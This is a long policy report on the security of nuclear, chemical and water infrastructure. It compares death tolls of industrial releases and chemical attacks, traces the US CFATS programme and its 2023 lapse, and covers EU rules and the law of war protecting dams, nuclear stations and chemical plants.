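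Advanced reactors licensed under the newer Part 53 regulations can follow either section 73.54 or an alternative, according to the NRC. The alternative, the eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, requires protection to match the potential consequences of an attack. A plant that could not expose anyone off site to a significant dose may therefore need less protection. The alternative asks for "reasonable assurance" and section 73.54 for "high assurance", but the NRC decided in 2016 that the two phrases mean the same thing in its security rules.

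### Do digital controls and small reactors raise the risk?

Plants are replacing analogue controls partly because spare parts are becoming scarce and partly because digital equipment can detect many of its own faults. Critics worry that software is replacing relays, and that one flaw could disable several supposedly separate channels at once. The IAEA shares some of this concern. It links the number of vulnerabilities in a system to its complexity and advises making systems only as complex as their job requires.

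The disagreement is greater over small reactors, because some designers want to run several from one control room, or supervise them from a distant centre with few staff on site. This would create a connection that existing plants do not need and remove staff who could take over by hand, as some did in the July attacks on American water systems.

Designers reply that a small core holds less radioactive material and gives off less heat, so many of their reactors can cool themselves by natural circulation, without pumps or outside power. If the remote link failed, the reactor would shut down and cool on its own. NuScale, an American company, has built its protection system on chips whose logic is configured in the hardware instead of running as ordinary software, and the company says attacks over the internet cannot reach the system. Engineers still have to configure those chips, so a compromised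 supplier could be a problem.

The designers' argument is strong if the cooling really needs no signal and the remote centre cannot override the protection system. It is weaker if a valve must open on command, or if engineers can change the safety settings remotely. The IAEA's example rules would forbid remote maintenance of both the protection system and the system that controls reactor power. A remote control centre would therefore need roughly the same isolation as a control room on site, which may be expensive over a long distance. There is little operating experience to show whether the designers are right.

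The IAEA has acknowledged that its guidance has not kept up with new technology. Its *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025), a plan to revise NSS 33-T, lists small reactors, cloud computing and AI among the developments that the 2018 document does not address. It also proposes that the revision consider remote operation and maintenance, and targets publication in the first half of 2029.

### AI in nuclear security, 2025 and 2026

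Nuclear plants are starting to use AI, for instance to improve efficiency and detect threats. The IAEA has set up a research project on protecting these systems from manipulated data and misuse, according to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*. The project will also develop AI tools for assessing security. A panel at the IAEA's third conference on computer security, in May 2026, discussed the difficulty of regulating AI.

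Experts from regulators, industry and international organisations were more openly worried at a workshop in Vienna that June. They feared that regulators were falling behind AI developers and that nuclear security staff were falling behind their adversaries in using AI, according to *Managing Cybersecurity for Nuclear Security in the Age of AI* (2026), a summary by the workshop's host, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP).

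## How does the death toll of an industrial chemical release compare with a chemical weapons attack?

The deadliest industrial chemical release, at Bhopal in India in 1984, probably killed at least as many people as the deadliest chemical attack on civilians, at Halabja in Iraq in 1988. But most industrial releases kill nobody outside the site, and most attempts to use chemical weapons outside wartime have killed few people or none.

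| Event | Date | Deaths | Injuries | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Industrial releases** | | | | |
| Bhopal, India | 2–3 December 1984 | 5,295 officially; other counts run from about 3,800 to 23,000 | 568,292 officially | How long to keep counting, and which later deaths the gas caused |
| Graniteville, South Carolina | 6 January 2005 | 9 | 529 to 552 treated | Small |
| Institute, West Virginia | 22 April 2026 | 2 | At least 30 | Small |
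| Toledo, Ohio | 20 October 2026 | None reported | At least 35, minor | Based on early news reports |
| **Weapons attacks** | | | | |
| Halabja, Iraq | 16 March 1988 | About 3,200 to 5,000 | About 7,000 to 10,000 | No full count of the dead |
| Tokyo subway | 20 March 1995 | 13, or 14 with a victim who died in 2020 | More than 5,000 sought treatment | Many patients had mild symptoms or none |
| Ghouta, Syria | 21 August 2013 | 281 to about 1,500 | About 3,600 patients at three hospitals | Investigators had little access |

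Each row covers a single event. Chemical weapons killed about 91,000 people in the First World War, but over years of fighting.

None of the industrial releases began with hacking. At Graniteville, a railway crew had left a track switch in the wrong position, which sent a train carrying chlorine into a parked one. The cause of the Bhopal leak is disputed. Union Carbide, the American company that controlled the plant, has long blamed sabotage by an employee, though not through a computer, while Indian investigators blamed poor design and maintenance. These releases give some indication of how much harm a release can do, since a gas is equally poisonous however it escapes, but they cannot show how often an intruder would succeed in causing one.

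### Six counts of the dead at Bhopal

The leak at the Bhopal pesticide plant released about 42 tons of methyl isocyanate, a toxic ingredient. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Additional Compensation for Bhopal Gas Tragedy Victims*, around 3,828 people died on the day, though some sources give a much higher number. The Indian government put the total at 5,295 in a petition for more compensation, quoted by The Hindu. The Week (2022), an Indian news magazine, collected four other figures.

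| Deaths | Where the figure comes from | Period |
|---|---|---|
| About 3,828 | Summary of the court case | The day of the leak |
| 5,295 | Indian government's petition | Total from the disaster |
| 8,489 | Statistical model in a 2017 scientific paper | 1984 to 1993 |
| 9,667 | Indian Council of Medical Research | Up to 1994 |
| 15,248 | Survey by the state's gas relief department | Total from the disaster |
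| 23,000 | Statistical projection | Up to 2009 |

Much of the spread in these counts comes from the different periods they cover. Someone whose lungs the gas damaged might die ten years later, and only some counts would include that death. A doctor usually can't tell whether the gas caused a particular late death, so researchers compare death rates in exposed and unexposed neighbourhoods and attribute the excess to the disaster. Estimates of cancer deaths from Chernobyl have a similar problem.

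The two government totals are harder to reconcile. The state of Madhya Pradesh, which includes Bhopal, gave the Supreme Court a figure almost three times the national government's. By 2003 officials had paid about 15,180 death claims, close to the state's figure, so the two governments probably disagreed about which deaths to attribute to the gas. Compensation was also at stake, since Union Carbide had paid $470 million in 1989 under a settlement that assumed about 3,000 deaths. The court rejected the national government's petition in March 2023, according to Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow*.

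The figure of 23,000 deserves the most caution because nobody counted most of those deaths. Going from 9,667 in 1994 to 23,000 in 2009 would take almost 900 more deaths a year, but a state research centre found 370 deaths in 2000, according to The Week. Unless that year was unusual or the centre missed many deaths, the projection looks too high. A toll of around 10,000 to 15,000 seems more plausible, though the true figure could fall outside that range.

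### Why the Ghouta counts differ

In Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus, rockets carrying a nerve agent killed people within hours, so late deaths explain little of the disagreement over the death toll. Estimates differ mainly because no outside body could go from house to house counting the dead in the opposition-held area, which government forces had besieged.

French analysts counted 281 deaths in 47 videos, according to Scientific American's *French Report Concludes Syrian Government Used Sarin*. Doctors Without Borders, a medical charity, knew of 355 deaths among patients at three hospitals it supported in the area. Both figures are minimums, since many victims must have died without reaching those hospitals or appearing on film. Britain reported "at least 350" deaths and the United States 1,429, according to South China Morning Post's *US and Britain agree Syrian used sarin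 in chemical attacks*.

US officials combined reports from medical staff, witnesses, videos and social media. They called the result preliminary and thought the true toll might be higher, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. toll for Syria higher than others’*. A British official attributed the difference between the two countries' estimates to London having published a few days earlier. The American figure may be closer to the truth, but it can't be nearly as exact as it looks, and the US government did not publish a list of names for others to check. Human Rights Watch, after its own investigation, wrote only that the attacks had killed hundreds of civilians.

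The Halabja death toll is similarly uncertain, because Iraqi aircraft bombed the town during a war and survivors buried many of the dead in mass graves. Later interviews with survivors identified about 3,200 of the dead by name, but the more common estimate is 5,000. In Tokyo, where the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on subway trains, hospitals recorded the deaths accurately. The number of injured is less clear, because more than 5,000 people went to hospital but only about 1,000 were moderately or severely ill.

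### What ordinary releases do

The recent American accidents are more typical than Bhopal. The Graniteville accident killed nine people, according to the Federal Highway Administration: a member of the train crew, six workers at a nearby plant, a subcontractor making deliveries and one person at home. The agency counted 552 people treated for injuries, including 69 admitted to hospital. The CDC, the US public health agency, reports that at least 529 people sought treatment.

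In April 2026, two workers died at Catalyst Refiners in Institute, West Virginia, when a chemical reaction produced hydrogen sulphide. Four of the injured were in a serious condition. The company was closing the site and had already removed most of the equipment (gHale, 2026, *Details Revealed in Fatal WV Gas Release*).

The October leak in Toledo involved a chemical used in coatings and plastics. Officials ordered nearly 1,000 people to leave and more than 50,000 to stay indoors, according to Xinhua's *Chemical tank leak prompts evacuation in Ohio* (2026). Hospitals treated at least 35 people, mostly for sore eyes or throats. That is fewer than one in 1,000 of those told to stay indoors, though the order may have prevented injuries. The mayor blamed an employee's error, according to ABC News' *Ohio mayor says employee error caused chemical leak, lifts evacuation orders* (2026).

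A larger sample gives similar results. *Chemical Facility Security* (Schierow, 2006), a review for the US Congress, cites a University of Pennsylvania study of 14,500 sites that handled dangerous chemicals. Between June 1994 and June 1999, the sites reported 1,913 accidents, which killed 33 employees and injured 1,897. The accidents killed no one else, but they injured 141 other people and forced more than 200,000 residents to evacuate or take shelter.

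This comes to about one death for every 58 accidents. But the average depends heavily on whether the sample includes a disaster. Adding one accident with Bhopal's official toll would raise the average to 2.8 deaths per accident, more than 160 times as high. Five years without a disaster therefore provide little evidence about the worst that could happen.

The death tolls in Tokyo and Halabja are not typical of chemical attacks, just as Bhopal's is not typical of industrial accidents. John Parachini, an expert on weapons proliferation, told Congress in 1999 that a database of 105 American incidents since 1900 contained only one death from a chemical or biological attack.

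### Worst-case zones under American law

Under the EPA's Risk Management Program, a site that holds more than a set quantity of a listed substance must work out how far a release could reach, but American regulators do not try to predict how many people it would kill. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) describes the distance analysis as one part of a plan that also covers accident history, prevention and emergency response.

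The owner starts with a worst-case scenario, which EPA defines as the release of the largest quantity from the failure of a single vessel or process line that results in the greatest distance to an "endpoint". For a toxic gas, the endpoint is a concentration that a person could breathe for an hour without irreversible harm or symptoms that would make escape difficult. Beyond that distance, a short exposure is no longer likely to cause serious injury.

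Next, the owner draws a circle around the release point, with that distance as its radius, and counts everyone who lives inside. EPA's *How must an owner estimate the population when defining off-site impacts?* calls for two significant digits, so 1,234,000 residents would become 1,200,000. The result is a count of people who might be in the path of a release, which differs in several ways from a forecast of deaths.

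A cloud of gas generally moves in one direction. If it covered a 30-degree wedge of the circle, it would reach a twelfth of the area, or about 100,000 of those 1,200,000 people if they were evenly spread. Many of them would breathe too little to suffer serious harm, since the edge of the zone marks a level at which most people could still escape. Others would shelter indoors or leave.

The calculation also uses deliberately pessimistic weather assumptions, and the owner may not count on active safeguards such as alarms, control systems and pressure relief to reduce the release. EPA's *Communication with the Public* (2013) therefore advises companies not to describe the worst-case distance as a "public danger zone". It warns that the models can be wrong in either direction, especially beyond about six miles.

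Most sites with neighbours inside the worst-case zone must also prepare an alternative scenario, a smaller and more realistic release in which the owner can assume that safeguards work. In a Justice Department analysis cited by Schierow, more than 7,000 sites had a worst-case scenario that could affect over 1,000 people, but fewer than 1,700 had an alternative scenario that could affect that many.

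Neither scenario fits a cyberattack well. The alternative scenario may give credit to alarms and automatic valves that an intruder could disable. The worst-case scenario gives them no credit, but it also gives none to mechanical relief valves, which an intruder cannot reprogram. Schierow notes that each worst-case figure covers a single process and that about 70% of sites hold more than that, so the method could understate the consequences of a deliberate attack.

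Britain's national risk register instead uses a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out highly unlikely variations. The UK Cabinet Office's *Accidental large toxic chemical release from an onshore major hazard (COMAH) site* assumes a large accidental release of toxic gas near an urban area, which could kill people. This scenario is closer to a forecast than an American zone is, but the register compares risks facing the whole country and does not estimate the death toll for each plant.

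### The planning figure of 17,500 deaths

The best-known American estimate of deaths comes from one of 15 scenarios that the White House's Homeland Security Council issued in July 2004. In it, terrorists use explosives to release a large quantity of chlorine from an industrial site. The planning figures were 17,500 deaths, 10,000 severe injuries and 100,000 other casualties. A summary of the scenarios reproduced by Brookings (2016) gives 6,000 deaths for a nerve agent attack on three office buildings and 350 for an attack on petroleum facilities.

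On these figures, an attack on a chlorine tank would kill almost three times as many people as a nerve agent attack. But the scenarios were exercises for federal, state and local agencies, which needed demanding cases to prepare for. The scenarios did not include estimates of how likely either event was. The chlorine scenario also begins with an explosion that breaks the tank open, so it is a poor guide to what somebody could do through the plant's computers.

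In June 2005, Robert Stephan, an official at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), gave Congress a lower number. The department's best estimate for the highest-risk facility in the country was fewer than 10,000 deaths, with fewer than 40,000 people showing any effects, including minor skin irritation. DHS attributed the change to better modelling. The new estimate was at least 43% below the planning figure, but its upper limit was still more than 1,000 times the death toll at Graniteville.

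In 2002 The Washington Post mistakenly reported that a classified Army study had found that an attack on a chemical plant could injure or kill up to 2.4 million people. The Army later explained that this was the number who might ask for medical treatment, according to Schierow. That number can be far higher than the death toll, as it was in Tokyo, where hundreds of people sought care for every death.

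The National Academies' *Terrorism and the Chemical Infrastructure* (2006), a study by a committee of outside experts, called casualty estimates for deliberate attacks controversial. The committee therefore based its conclusions on the tolls of past accidents rather than on disputed models. It acknowledged that an attacker would try to cause more harm than a random fault would cause, but pointed out that the attacker would not control many factors, such as the quality of the emergency response.

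Accident records are the better starting point because they count actual deaths. But they are least informative about the rare disasters that matter most, and planners who prepared only for an accident like Graniteville would be unprepared for one like Bhopal. A figure like 17,500 is reasonable for estimating how many hospital beds a region might need, but much less suitable for judging whether a plant crosses a threshold defined by number of deaths, such as those in some AI policies.

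### Including the chance of success

All of these tolls assume that the attack works. A fairer comparison multiplies each toll by the chance of success:

expected deaths per attempt = chance of success × deaths if the attempt succeeds

The death tolls in this table are published figures, but the chances of success are invented to show how the calculation behaves.

| Event | Deaths if it succeeds | Assumed chance of success | Expected deaths per attempt |
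|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine planning scenario | 17,500 | 1 in 100 | 175 |
| Chlorine planning scenario | 17,500 | 1 in 1,000 | 17.5 |
| Nerve agent planning scenario | 6,000 | 1 in 100 | 60 |
| A release like Graniteville | 9 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 |
| An attack like Tokyo | 13 | 1 in 100 | 0.13 |

The planning figures give the chlorine attack a higher expected death toll if both attacks are equally likely to succeed, but a lower one if the chlorine attack is ten times less likely to succeed. With the tolls of two real events, both attacks average less than one death per attempt, and the difference between them is small. Using the Graniteville toll rather than the planning scenario's changes the chlorine estimate by a factor of almost 2,000, so the assumption about deaths matters at least as much as the assumption about success.

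A cyberattack's chance of success is the chance of defeating every software layer multiplied by the chance that the mechanical protection then fails. In the earlier ammonia tank example, the relief valve left an intruder who had defeated every software layer with only a 1 in 100 chance of causing a release. If the same were true of the chlorine tank, expected deaths would be 175 multiplied by the chance of defeating the software layers. Even if the intruder were certain to defeat them, the expected harm would be no greater than that of a nerve agent attempt with a 3% chance of success. At a tank with no mechanical layer, the cyberattack could easily have the higher expected death toll.

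Nobody knows how likely either kind of attack is to succeed. In 1999, government auditors reported that, according to experts, terrorists would need less sophistication to use toxic industrial chemicals than to cause mass casualties with some chemical weapons. That suggests the industrial route is more likely to succeed, but the experts were not discussing cyberattacks.

Too few attacks on chemical sites have been recorded to show how likely one is to kill many people. A database cited by the National Academies, with incidents dating back to 1933, listed only ten possible attacks on chemical infrastructure, two of them probably accidents. Only one of the confirmed attacks had significant consequences, and those were damage to property. Even if all eight remaining cases were failed attempts to kill many people, the record could not rule out a fairly high chance of success, because a method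 that works 31% of the time would still fail eight times in a row about once in 20. Most of the attackers may have had other aims anyway.

A yearly estimate of deaths would also depend on the number of attempted attacks, which is another unknown. EPA does not require companies to calculate numerical risks even for accidents, because the data are usually missing.

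## Who checks the security of chemical plants and water works?

At most American chemical plants, no federal official now checks whether the computers are secure. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, checked about 3,200 sites under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) until 28 July 2023, when Congress let the programme's legal authority expire. The federal rules that remain at most of these plants are meant to prevent accidents. CFATS never covered public water systems.

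### How the American programme worked

CISA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2007. The programme listed more than 300 "chemicals of interest", including chlorine and ammonia, that somebody might release on site, steal to make a weapon, or mix with something like water to cause harm. A facility that acquired more than a set quantity of a listed chemical had 60 days to fill in an online survey, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

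CISA used the answers to judge how vulnerable the site was, how much harm an attack could do and how likely terrorists were to attack it. It screened out most sites at this stage. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reports that about 45,000 American facilities had hazardous chemicals in 2023 and that CISA had classed 7% of them as high-risk. CISA sorted the high-risk sites into four tiers and gave each site 120 days to submit a vulnerability assessment and a security plan.

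The plan had to meet 18 performance standards, which covered subjects from fences to computers, but each site chose how to meet them. Inspectors visited before CISA approved the plan and were then supposed to return every two years. If a site didn't follow its plan, CISA could order corrections and seek fines.

Sites also had to check staff and unescorted visitors against the federal terrorist watchlist. Companies cannot see the list, so many sent names to CISA. They could also rely on other federal schemes, such as the identity card for port workers. DHS told GAO that CISA had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list. The vetting cost CISA about $500,000 a year. Being on the list does not prove that someone planned an attack, and a watchlist would probably not have stopped someone like Vitek Boden, who attacked the Maroochy sewage system over a grudge.

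### What inspectors checked on the computers

The eighth standard required sites to deter cyber sabotage, including unauthorised access to critical process controls. In 2009, eight years before the Triton attack, DHS published guidance that listed the safety instrumented system (SIS) among the systems a site might treat as critical. The guidance described a model plant whose SIS had no unsecured remote access and could not be compromised through its connection to the control system. But the guidance was not binding, and a site could propose another way to meet the standard.

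CISA based the depth of its reviews on how much a site relied on networked computers to control or protect its listed chemicals. In February 2020 officials estimated that 76% of sites relied on them minimally, 20% partially and 4%, or about 130 sites, significantly. Any inspector could review a site in the minimal group, but the most computerised sites needed a specialist cyber analyst. The programme had two such analysts in July 2019.

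Inspectors read policies and network maps, interviewed staff and toured control rooms. They did not test a site's defences or touch its network, because that might have disrupted production. They could ask staff to demonstrate that a security measure worked, but if company policy forbade this, staff could offer documents instead. An inspector might therefore have noticed that an SIS was poorly isolated, but probably not that somebody had altered its program.

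### Why Congress let it lapse

In the last week of July 2023, the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend CFATS for two years (Axios, 2023). The Senate was about to leave for the summer, so Senator Gary Peters, the Democrat who chaired its homeland security committee, asked for unanimous consent, which lets a bill pass quickly if no senator objects. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected.

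According to the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), Paul offered to let the extension through if the Senate attached his own bill, which would have required a check on whether each new proposal duplicated existing programmes. Peters refused because several committees had concerns about the bill and it was unrelated to chemical plants.

Paul argued that companies already had good reason to protect their plants, since insurers insisted on precautions such as fences. He said the rules were costly and kept small firms out of the industry. He also said that GAO had found much of the programme duplicated other agencies' work, and that the committee had held no hearings on whether the programme worked.

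The argument that owners will protect their plants out of self-interest is weakest for a toxic release. Insurance gives an owner a reason to protect the plant, but much of the harm may fall on neighbours, and the owner may not pay for all of it. Paul's point about the missing hearings was stronger, because so little had been measured.

Dow, BASF and the industry's main trade groups supported renewing the rules. Paul said big companies like regulation because it burdens smaller rivals. That may be part of the reason, but the American Chemistry Council's *Congress Must Act* gives another: the programme let companies vet employees against the terrorist database, which they cannot buy access to, and work with DHS to identify cyber threats.

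Supporters had few other ways to get the extension through the Senate. Chemical Facility Security News (2025), a specialist blog, argued that most senators never considered the subject important enough to justify floor time for a full debate. Adding the extension to a larger bill in committee would have required the cooperation of the committee's leaders. Paul was its senior Republican and became chairman in January 2025.

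### From compulsory to voluntary

On 28 July, CISA lost its authority to inspect sites under CFATS and to require them to report their chemicals or follow their security plans, according to a notice on its *CFATS Risk-Based Performance Standard (RBPS) 8* page. The roughly 100 inspectors kept their jobs but moved to voluntary programs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*.

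They now worked on ChemLock, a free service that offers assessments, exercises and training to any site that asks. Kelly Murray, then CISA's head of chemical security, wrote four months after the lapse that ChemLock was no replacement for the programme. Murray (2023), in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*, estimated that at least 200 more facilities had acquired chemicals that needed better protection, and that companies had decided, without federal vetting, whether to give access to about 36,000 people. Murray thought CISA would probably have found somebody on the watchlist among them, which is reasonable because 36,000 checks would produce about one match at the programme's overall rate.

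Then the voluntary service shrank too. CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later. CISA ended most on-site ChemLock assessments, and by May 2026 it had also limited its on-site penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a network to find its weaknesses. It still offers training, written guidance and remote scans of internet-facing systems. Companies told GAO they no longer knew whom to call.

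CFATS still appears to be lapsed as of December 2026. GAO described it as discontinued in September, and there is no sign that Congress has revived it since. Two amendments proposed in the House did not revive it. One by Andrew Garbarino, published by the House Rules Committee, would have set aside $70 million to run the programme. The other, by Laurel Lee, was to the annual defence bill, according to 3E, a chemical compliance company.

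Garbarino now chairs the House homeland security committee, for which GAO wrote its 2026 report. GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer voluntary vetting against the watchlist. DHS rejected the recommendation in August, citing privacy, legal problems and cost.

### Did the programme reduce the risk?

Nobody has measured how much DHS's security requirements reduced the vulnerability of high-risk chemical sites. GAO recommended in 2018 that DHS track this, but DHS had still not done so by April 2020. By then, its cybersecurity guidance for the sites was more than ten years old. Two industry associations said their larger members had outgrown the guidance, although one of them thought smaller companies probably still found it useful. Nathan Anderson, who directed GAO's 2020 audit, told Chemistry World that there was "very little assurance that facilities are, in fact, secured".

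Inspections provide the best evidence in the programme's favour. Before the lapse, CISA carried out about 160 a month, and more than a third found a security gap, which the site then had to fix. CISA officials said the gaps included unmonitored intrusion detectors and missing background checks. But the same figure is also evidence against the programme, since many sites still had gaps after 16 years of regulation.

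CISA told GAO that it had not assessed the effects of ending the programme, and it no longer keeps the old inspection data in a usable form, which makes it hard to compare sites with and without the rules. CFATS probably made many sites harder to rob or walk into, but it is much less clear that it would have stopped a skilled intruder from reaching an SIS, because inspectors never tested for that.

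### What the accident rules leave out

Two federal rules still apply to many of the same plants. A 1992 process safety standard from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers, and EPA's Risk Management Program, which covers nearly 12,000 sites, protects people nearby. Both require sites that hold hazardous chemicals above set quantities to analyse their hazards, maintain their equipment and train their staff. OSHA's maintenance requirement explicitly covers alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown systems, and EPA applies almost the same requirements as OSHA to the most hazardous processes.

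These rules were written with accidents in mind, and neither explicitly requires a search for tampering. A controller carrying dormant malware like Triton might well pass a routine test of the shutdown system on an ammonia tank, which checks whether the valve closes when the level gets too high.

OSHA's standard requires inspections and tests to follow recognised good engineering practice. IEC 61511 calls for a security risk assessment, so OSHA could argue that a plant without one had fallen short of that practice. But a plant manager who read only the OSHA rule would not learn that a security assessment was expected.

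CFATS excluded plants at ports because they already had security plans under maritime law. In January 2025 the Coast Guard issued a rule that extends those plans to computer systems, including OT. Each facility must appoint a cybersecurity officer, assess its systems and submit a cybersecurity plan for approval by July 2027. It must also arrange a penetration test when it renews the plan. A chemical plant with a dock could therefore face a stricter check than CFATS imposed, even though an identical inland plant faces none.

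Many inland plants may soon at least have to report attacks. A 2022 law requires critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA, but leaves CISA to define which companies it covers. *CISA Sends CIRCIA Reporting Final Rule to OMB* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reported that the final rule had reached the White House for review at the start of October, a year after Congress's deadline. Such a rule helps only after a company notices an attack, and the Saudi plant's staff did not notice theirs at first.

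### Water works and the failed 2023 plan

Since 2018, a separate law has required community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including risks to their computers, and certify to EPA that they have done so. They do not have to submit the assessment itself. About four-fifths of community systems are too small for the law to apply. In May 2024, EPA said that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating some part of the law.

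EPA had tried to go further in March 2023. States already inspect water systems every few years in sanitary surveys, which cover areas including pumps, treatment and storage. EPA told states that these surveys must also cover the cybersecurity of any OT a system used. The requirement would have covered small utilities too, without a new law.

Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, arguing that EPA had created a new requirement without following the proper process. Two water industry associations joined them, partly out of concern about the cost to small utilities. A federal appeals court paused the plan in July 2023, the month that CFATS lapsed, and EPA withdrew it that October. The court never ruled on whether the plan was lawful.

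In 2024 EPA's inspector general found vulnerabilities at hundreds of water utilities, as Cybersecurity Dive noted in its coverage of the July 2026 attacks on American water systems. After those attacks, the National Association of Water Companies urged Congress to create an organisation to advise EPA on uniform cybersecurity standards. It would work much like the body that writes reliability standards for the electric grid. The American Water Works Association, which had joined the lawsuit against the 2023 plan, asked Congress for similar support, along with more money and training.

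This is less of a reversal than it looks, because the association had long favoured standards that the industry helped to write. Such standards would probably be more practical than ones a state sanitary inspector had to interpret alone. But a small town that can't afford to replace an exposed modem won't be able to afford compliance without outside funding. The $9 million in grants that New York has announced for firewalls, testing and other improvements covers only that state.

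### Europe's two directives

The European Union also has separate laws for accidents and cybersecurity, but its cybersecurity law covers both chemical companies and water utilities.

The EU's law on major chemical accidents is the Seveso III directive of 2012, named after an Italian town contaminated by dioxin from a chemical plant in 1976. It covers about 12,000 sites, divided into two tiers by how much hazardous material they hold. Inspectors normally visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years. Upper-tier sites must also write a detailed safety report. The directive does not mention cyberattacks, but a national regulator can decide that preventing major accidents includes preventing those caused by cyberattacks. Britain's Health and Safety Executive took that view of the British rules based on Seveso III, and its inspectors have guidance on the cybersecurity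 of control and safety systems.

The EU's 2022 cybersecurity law, NIS2, requires companies to manage the risks to their networks and to give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. It generally applies to organisations with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover, so many small water utilities are exempt, as they are under the American law.

NIS2 classes large drinking-water suppliers as "essential" entities, which regulators can audit routinely. It usually classes chemical manufacturers as only "important", and regulators step in when they have some evidence that a company is not complying. That seems the wrong way round for a plant whose failure could poison a neighbourhood. Member states were supposed to write NIS2 into national law by October 2024, but in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 for not fully doing so.

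### One ammonia plant under each rule

Suppose a private company with 80 staff makes fertiliser at an inland site and keeps 100 tonnes of ammonia there. Its SIS runs on programmable controllers connected to the plant network. The table shows whether each rule would require anyone to check those controllers for tampering.

| Rule | Does it apply? | Would it require a check for tampering? |
|---|---|---|
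| CFATS, before 28 July 2023 | Yes, if CISA ranked the site as high-risk | Partly: the site had to protect critical controls, but inspectors did not test them |
| CFATS, December 2026 | No | No |
| OSHA process safety standard | Yes | Not explicitly: the shutdown system has to work when tested |
| EPA Risk Management Program | Yes | Not explicitly, for the same reason |
| Coast Guard cyber rule | Only if the plant were a regulated port facility | Probably, as part of the assessment and penetration test |
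| 2018 water law | No | No |
| Seveso III, if the plant were in the EU | Yes, in the lower tier | Not explicitly |
| NIS2, if the plant were in the EU | Yes, as an "important" entity | Partly: the company must manage the risk but can choose how |

No US federal rule would explicitly require this company to compare the program on its safety controllers with an approved copy. A careful company would do so anyway, and its insurer or its own engineering standards might require it. If the plant received ammonia by river barge, the Coast Guard would expect a cybersecurity plan by July 2027.

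## What law forbids attacks that release hazardous substances?

No treaty deals specifically with hacking a hazardous plant, but older laws forbid most ways of causing a release. Which laws apply depends on whether there is a war, whether the attacker works for a state, and whether the material is radioactive. The strictest wartime rule protects dams and nuclear power stations but not chemical plants.

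### Dams, dykes and nuclear power stations in war

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, limits how both sides may fight, whoever started the war. Its main text on hazardous sites is Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that covers wars between states. The danger had been clear since 1943, when British bombers breached two German dams, the Möhne and the Eder, and the floods killed about 1,300 people.

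Article 56 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacking a dam, a dyke or a nuclear power station if the attack may release "dangerous forces", such as water or radiation, and so cause severe losses among civilians. It also forbids attacking military targets at or near the site if this could have the same result. The prohibition holds even if the site is a military target, however much the attacker would gain.

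Zeith and Giorgou are legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war. In *Dangerous forces* (2022), they explain that a release only has to be foreseeable, not probable, to meet the test, and that the attacker has to rule it out. They also count people who would die of radiation-related illness years later. This matters for reactors because most of the deaths scientists projected after Chernobyl were of this kind.

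A nuclear power station can lose its protection if it supplies electricity in "regular, significant and direct support of military operations" and an attack is the only feasible way to stop that support. Zeith and Giorgou interpret "direct support" as excluding power fed into a national grid that the army also uses. Attacking the station might also not be the only feasible option, because the attacker might be able to cut a power line further along. A dam can lose its protection under similar conditions, but only if it is used for something other than its normal function. Even when a station or dam has lost its protection, the attacker must take all practical precautions against a release.

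### Why chemical plants are left out

The drafters deliberately kept the list short. Several governments wanted it to cover more, including oil storage, but did not succeed, according to the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Dams* (2022), a series by the law professor Michael Schmitt. Schmitt gives a factory that might release toxic chemicals as an example of a target the article doesn't cover. The article also doesn't cover nuclear sites that don't generate electricity, such as enrichment plants.

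This list is hard to justify by danger alone. *Collateral damage estimates and the acceptability of attacks on industrial sites*, by the British environmental charity CEOBS, cites Bhopal and Seveso as evidence that chemical sites also contain dangerous forces. In 2017, shells landed near waterworks in eastern Ukraine that stored liquefied chlorine, and UN experts warned that a leak could kill anyone within 200 metres. The ICRC recommends that armies treat chemical plants and refineries as if they were on the list, but its recommendation isn't binding.

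The general rules do protect chemical plants. Under the rule of distinction, armies may attack only military objectives, which are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. A plant that makes fertiliser for farms would not normally qualify, but one that supplies an explosives factory might. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions, such as choosing the weapon and timing likely to harm civilians least.

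Unlike Article 56, proportionality lets a commander weigh civilian deaths against military gain. If a chemical plant made most of the enemy's explosives, an attack that killed some people nearby might be lawful. The difference between the two rules probably matters less near a city, since few military gains could justify releasing poisonous gas over one. The duty to take precautions could even favour hacking, because an army that can safely halt production through the plant's computers may have to do that instead of bombing a chemical tank.

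The protocol also forbids methods of war that are likely to cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the natural environment. The damage must meet all three conditions, and the negotiators mostly understood "long-term" to mean decades. Fallout from a reactor could last that long, but a cloud of chlorine or ammonia usually disperses much sooner, so it probably wouldn't meet the test even if it killed many people.

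Article 54 gives waterworks some extra protection. It forbids attacking drinking-water installations, or making them useless, in order to deny people the water. Locking operators out of their controls might make a waterworks useless without damaging it. But a court would have to find that the attackers meant to deprive people of water, and some attackers may only want to cause fear.

### Which states the rules bind

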